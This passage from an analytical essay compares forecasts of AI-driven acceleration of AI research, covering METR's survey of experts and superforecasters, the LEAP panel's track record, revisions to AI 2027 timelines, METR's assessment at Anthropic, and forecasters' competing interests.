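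The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Participants then estimated it again, assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, closing most of the gap, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%.

The superforecasters seem to have doubted that AI would reach that standard by 2027, the date in the question, judging by their two figures. If p is the chance that it would, the overall chance of an acceleration is at least 18% × p, so an overall chance of 8% means p is at most 44%. This bound is rough, because medians of different answers need not fit together exactly. The experts may have given their figures because they expected AI to do such projects anyway, or because they thought success would reveal little about the pace of progress.

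Many participants already expected that by 2027 AI would beat people at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, so neither group thought this would mean much. One participant cited Epoch AI's interviews as evidence that novelty and open-ended planning matter more, and RE-Bench hardly tests either.

The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so they remained far apart.

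Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had matched people in all areas, and expected huge changes in energy use to follow. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and thought physical barriers and human intervention would prevent extreme outcomes. The two groups agreed fairly well about AI research once they knew what AI could do, but disagreed about the bottlenecks outside it. The study is suggestive at best, because it had only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

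### How the LEAP panel has scored

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's larger project, LEAP, which surveys forecasters every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The dates for some of its forecasts have passed, and others have come true early. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of these forecasts, including Todd's own as a panel member, with what happened. The table adds results from the institute's reports.

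| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% within weeks of the survey |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
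| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI gives substantial help in solving a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 60% chance by 2040 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. A forecast of 60% by 2040 allowed for an early proof, but it shows that the experts thought one this soon was unlikely. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant about 8% by the end of November 2026. Most forecasters presumably expected the yearly chance to rise, which would make the implied figure for 2026 even lower. Todd gave it 7% by December 2027. He dates the breakthrough to September, when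 OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

AI researchers outside the panel did worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

The coding forecast looks like an even bigger failure because AI reached the experts' 2030 figure almost at once, but the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the survey closed on 20 December 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one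 time in 20, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight out of 15.

The forecast also implied an odd slowdown. The experts expected the score to roughly double in a year, from one problem in 15 (about 7%) to 14%, and then to take four more years to reach 33%, which is only about one and a quarter doublings. Todd admits to a similar mistake in not fully appreciating that when AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also expected the fast progress that began in 2024 to slow down, but it didn't.

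All six results came sooner or were higher than forecast, or soon will be. The errors are related because better models improve test scores, revenue and mathematics together, so a forecaster who misjudged the models' general rate of improvement would have been wrong about nearly all six.

### Revisions, and a question about votes

The panel has since raised its forecasts slightly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert's expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89.

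The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that beats 90% of professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and gave 2050 as the median date if that happened. With the 20% chance of no such agreement included, the forecasts imply that agreement becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. Yet the experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. They evidently thought decades lay between reliable software agents and AI that could replace most office workers.

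One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But an answer of 23% would come from someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and could also come from someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. After criticism from forum users, including the blogger titotal, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

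A critic also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, which could have pushed answers upwards. In mathematics, at least, progress has since exceeded that scenario, in which AI would only rarely find new solutions to difficult problems in 2030. By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of them.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of automated AI research, is a story in which a leading company automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The five writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can still think that a later date is more likely than not. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as the date the writers expected.

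*AI 2027* made numerical predictions that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, they and Brendan Halstead put it at 70% to 90%. Revenue has exceeded the scenario's projection, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

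These writers graded their own forecasts, but an outsider reached a similar view. *AI 2027 Tracker* followed 53 predictions and by April 2026 rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were only starting to emerge or were too early to test. The success rate was therefore 51% across all the predictions, or 87% across the 31 with a clear result.

The scenario did worse on politics. The AI Futures Project, the group behind it, says its biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, which had not become as prominent in surveys as expected. The group also sees no sign that the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario placed in mid-2026.

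The AI Futures Project now publishes regular forecasts, at first for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple way to calculate the date. Let u be how many times as fast AI makes a programmer today. They assume that u − 1, the extra speed, doubles at a steady rate, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of about 20. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of five months, which gives

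months to an automated coder = 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 / (u − 1))

| How many times as fast AI makes programmers now | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff's estimate) | 13 | September 2027 |

Nobody knows the present speed-up well enough to choose between these rows. The lowest figure comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The highest comes from employees of an AI company. Lifland and Kokotajlo also projected dates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The group changed its forecasts again within three months.

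### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and that they guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

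Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

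This bears on the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot study. Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. If Anthropic followed that trend, its models are now improving 1.9 × 1.9, or about 3.6, times as fast as before 2024. For all developers, the combined speedup is about 2.7 times. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index, as the AI Futures Project assumes, then two years at Anthropic's current pace would bring about the event that experts gave a 20% chance. The calculation is crude, and part of the acceleration it includes came before AI was doing much research.

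*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must have become for AI to double the overall pace of progress. Because growth in computing power also contributes to progress, software has to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour contribute equally to better software, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find as progress speeds up, which gives about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If labour has only a third of the weight, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the square becomes a cube and the range of four to nine times becomes 8 to 27.

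Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which she says helps far more than having ten times as many colleagues. In her simplest projection, continued acceleration could produce superintelligence within a year.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly estimate that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4%. If nobody deliberately slows AI down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so capable that a company would prefer a staff of only such AIs to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

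| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Projecting the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Projecting the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Projecting staff's estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, so they share much of their evidence. They also depend on which value in METR's wide range is correct. If removing other causes lowers a total speed-up of 2 to 1.7, it would lower a total of 1.3 to about 1.2. That is no higher than the group's own figure for May 2026, so there would have been no recent acceleration to project.

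A forum post by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changes one assumption in the group's model by separating two kinds of research judgement. AI can practise predicting which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, because the larger run shows whether it was right. Judging whether a better score means a more useful model is much harder to learn, because no test gives a quick answer. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model's forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything is June 2027. If its judgement of real value improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029.

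Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, says that many others changed their forecasts after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

### One milestone, several dates

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates may have different milestones in mind. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026), Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the expected wait. She applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power stations that AI depends on. The table converts her approximate waiting times into calendar years.

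| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Adequacy in AI research | By about 2028 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | About 2030 |
| Cotra | Supremacy in AI research | By about 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all office work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | Automated AI research | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
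| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| LEAP experts | Panel agrees that AI beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens |

A superhuman AI researcher is a similar milestone to Cotra's parity, since in both cases AI without people is worth more than people without AI. The three-year difference in the table therefore reflected a real disagreement in April, though it may not now. In November Cotra wrote that METR's report pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, but she gave no new date for parity.

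She has also had to revise her shorter-term forecasts quickly. In January 2026 she predicted that by December AI would complete half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. At the time, the best model managed about five hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of 12 hours for a new model and raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of five to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

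Company leaders have more often predicted progress too early. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Eleven months after that deadline, the best models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic predicted AI on a par with Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027, now weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this forecast as a testable prediction and argued that it was unlikely to come true. AI has since produced proofs that would make a mathematician famous, but not comparable work in most other disciplines.

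Todd nevertheless thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who had expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

### Who has an interest in the answer

AI companies gain customers and investors if people believe that their models will soon replace researchers. In its latest statement on this, the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra believes METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. The threshold is part of Anthropic's safety policy, so the company could also have a reason to delay declaring that it has crossed it.

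OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, and OpenAI will help decide whether the target has been met. In September 2026 it said it had met its previous goal, an "automated research intern". A month later, its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A good human intern might do no better, but an outside test with a fixed pass mark would be a more convincing way to judge the next claim.

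Independent forecasters are not neutral either. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in AI development, and an early date makes that more urgent. But the group has moved its dates both earlier and later, and it publishes its wrong forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free in the project and needs the company's consent to see internal data. Cotra works for METR, though not on this assessment. Most LEAP panellists work outside AI companies and have less reason to favour early dates, but they have been less accurate about what AI can do.

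### Capability and impact

Almost all of these errors concern what AI can do. Most forecasters have so far been right about its effect on the economy. Todd, like most of the panel, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and there hasn't been one.

The forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics may still be right to expect slow change elsewhere, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence of how fast people can build power stations. Superforecasters gave extreme events, such as a doubling of world energy use, a tiny chance even after a tenfold acceleration. Nobody has yet seen an acceleration of that size, so their scepticism is untested.

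The two kinds of forecast are partly connected, however. Someone who expected little impact because AI would be weak has lost that reason and now needs to argue from bottlenecks. The LEAP experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels during nine months in which AI kept beating their forecasts, which suggests that most already relied on bottlenecks or have not yet changed their minds.

The forecasts about AI research will be tested years before the one about medicine. OpenAI's target and Clark's forecast both fall due in 2028, and METR's question about a threefold acceleration runs through the same year. The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause would leave them untested. For medicine, LEAP asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs by 2040. The median expert said 25%, while superforecasters, who are usually more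 cautious, said 45%.
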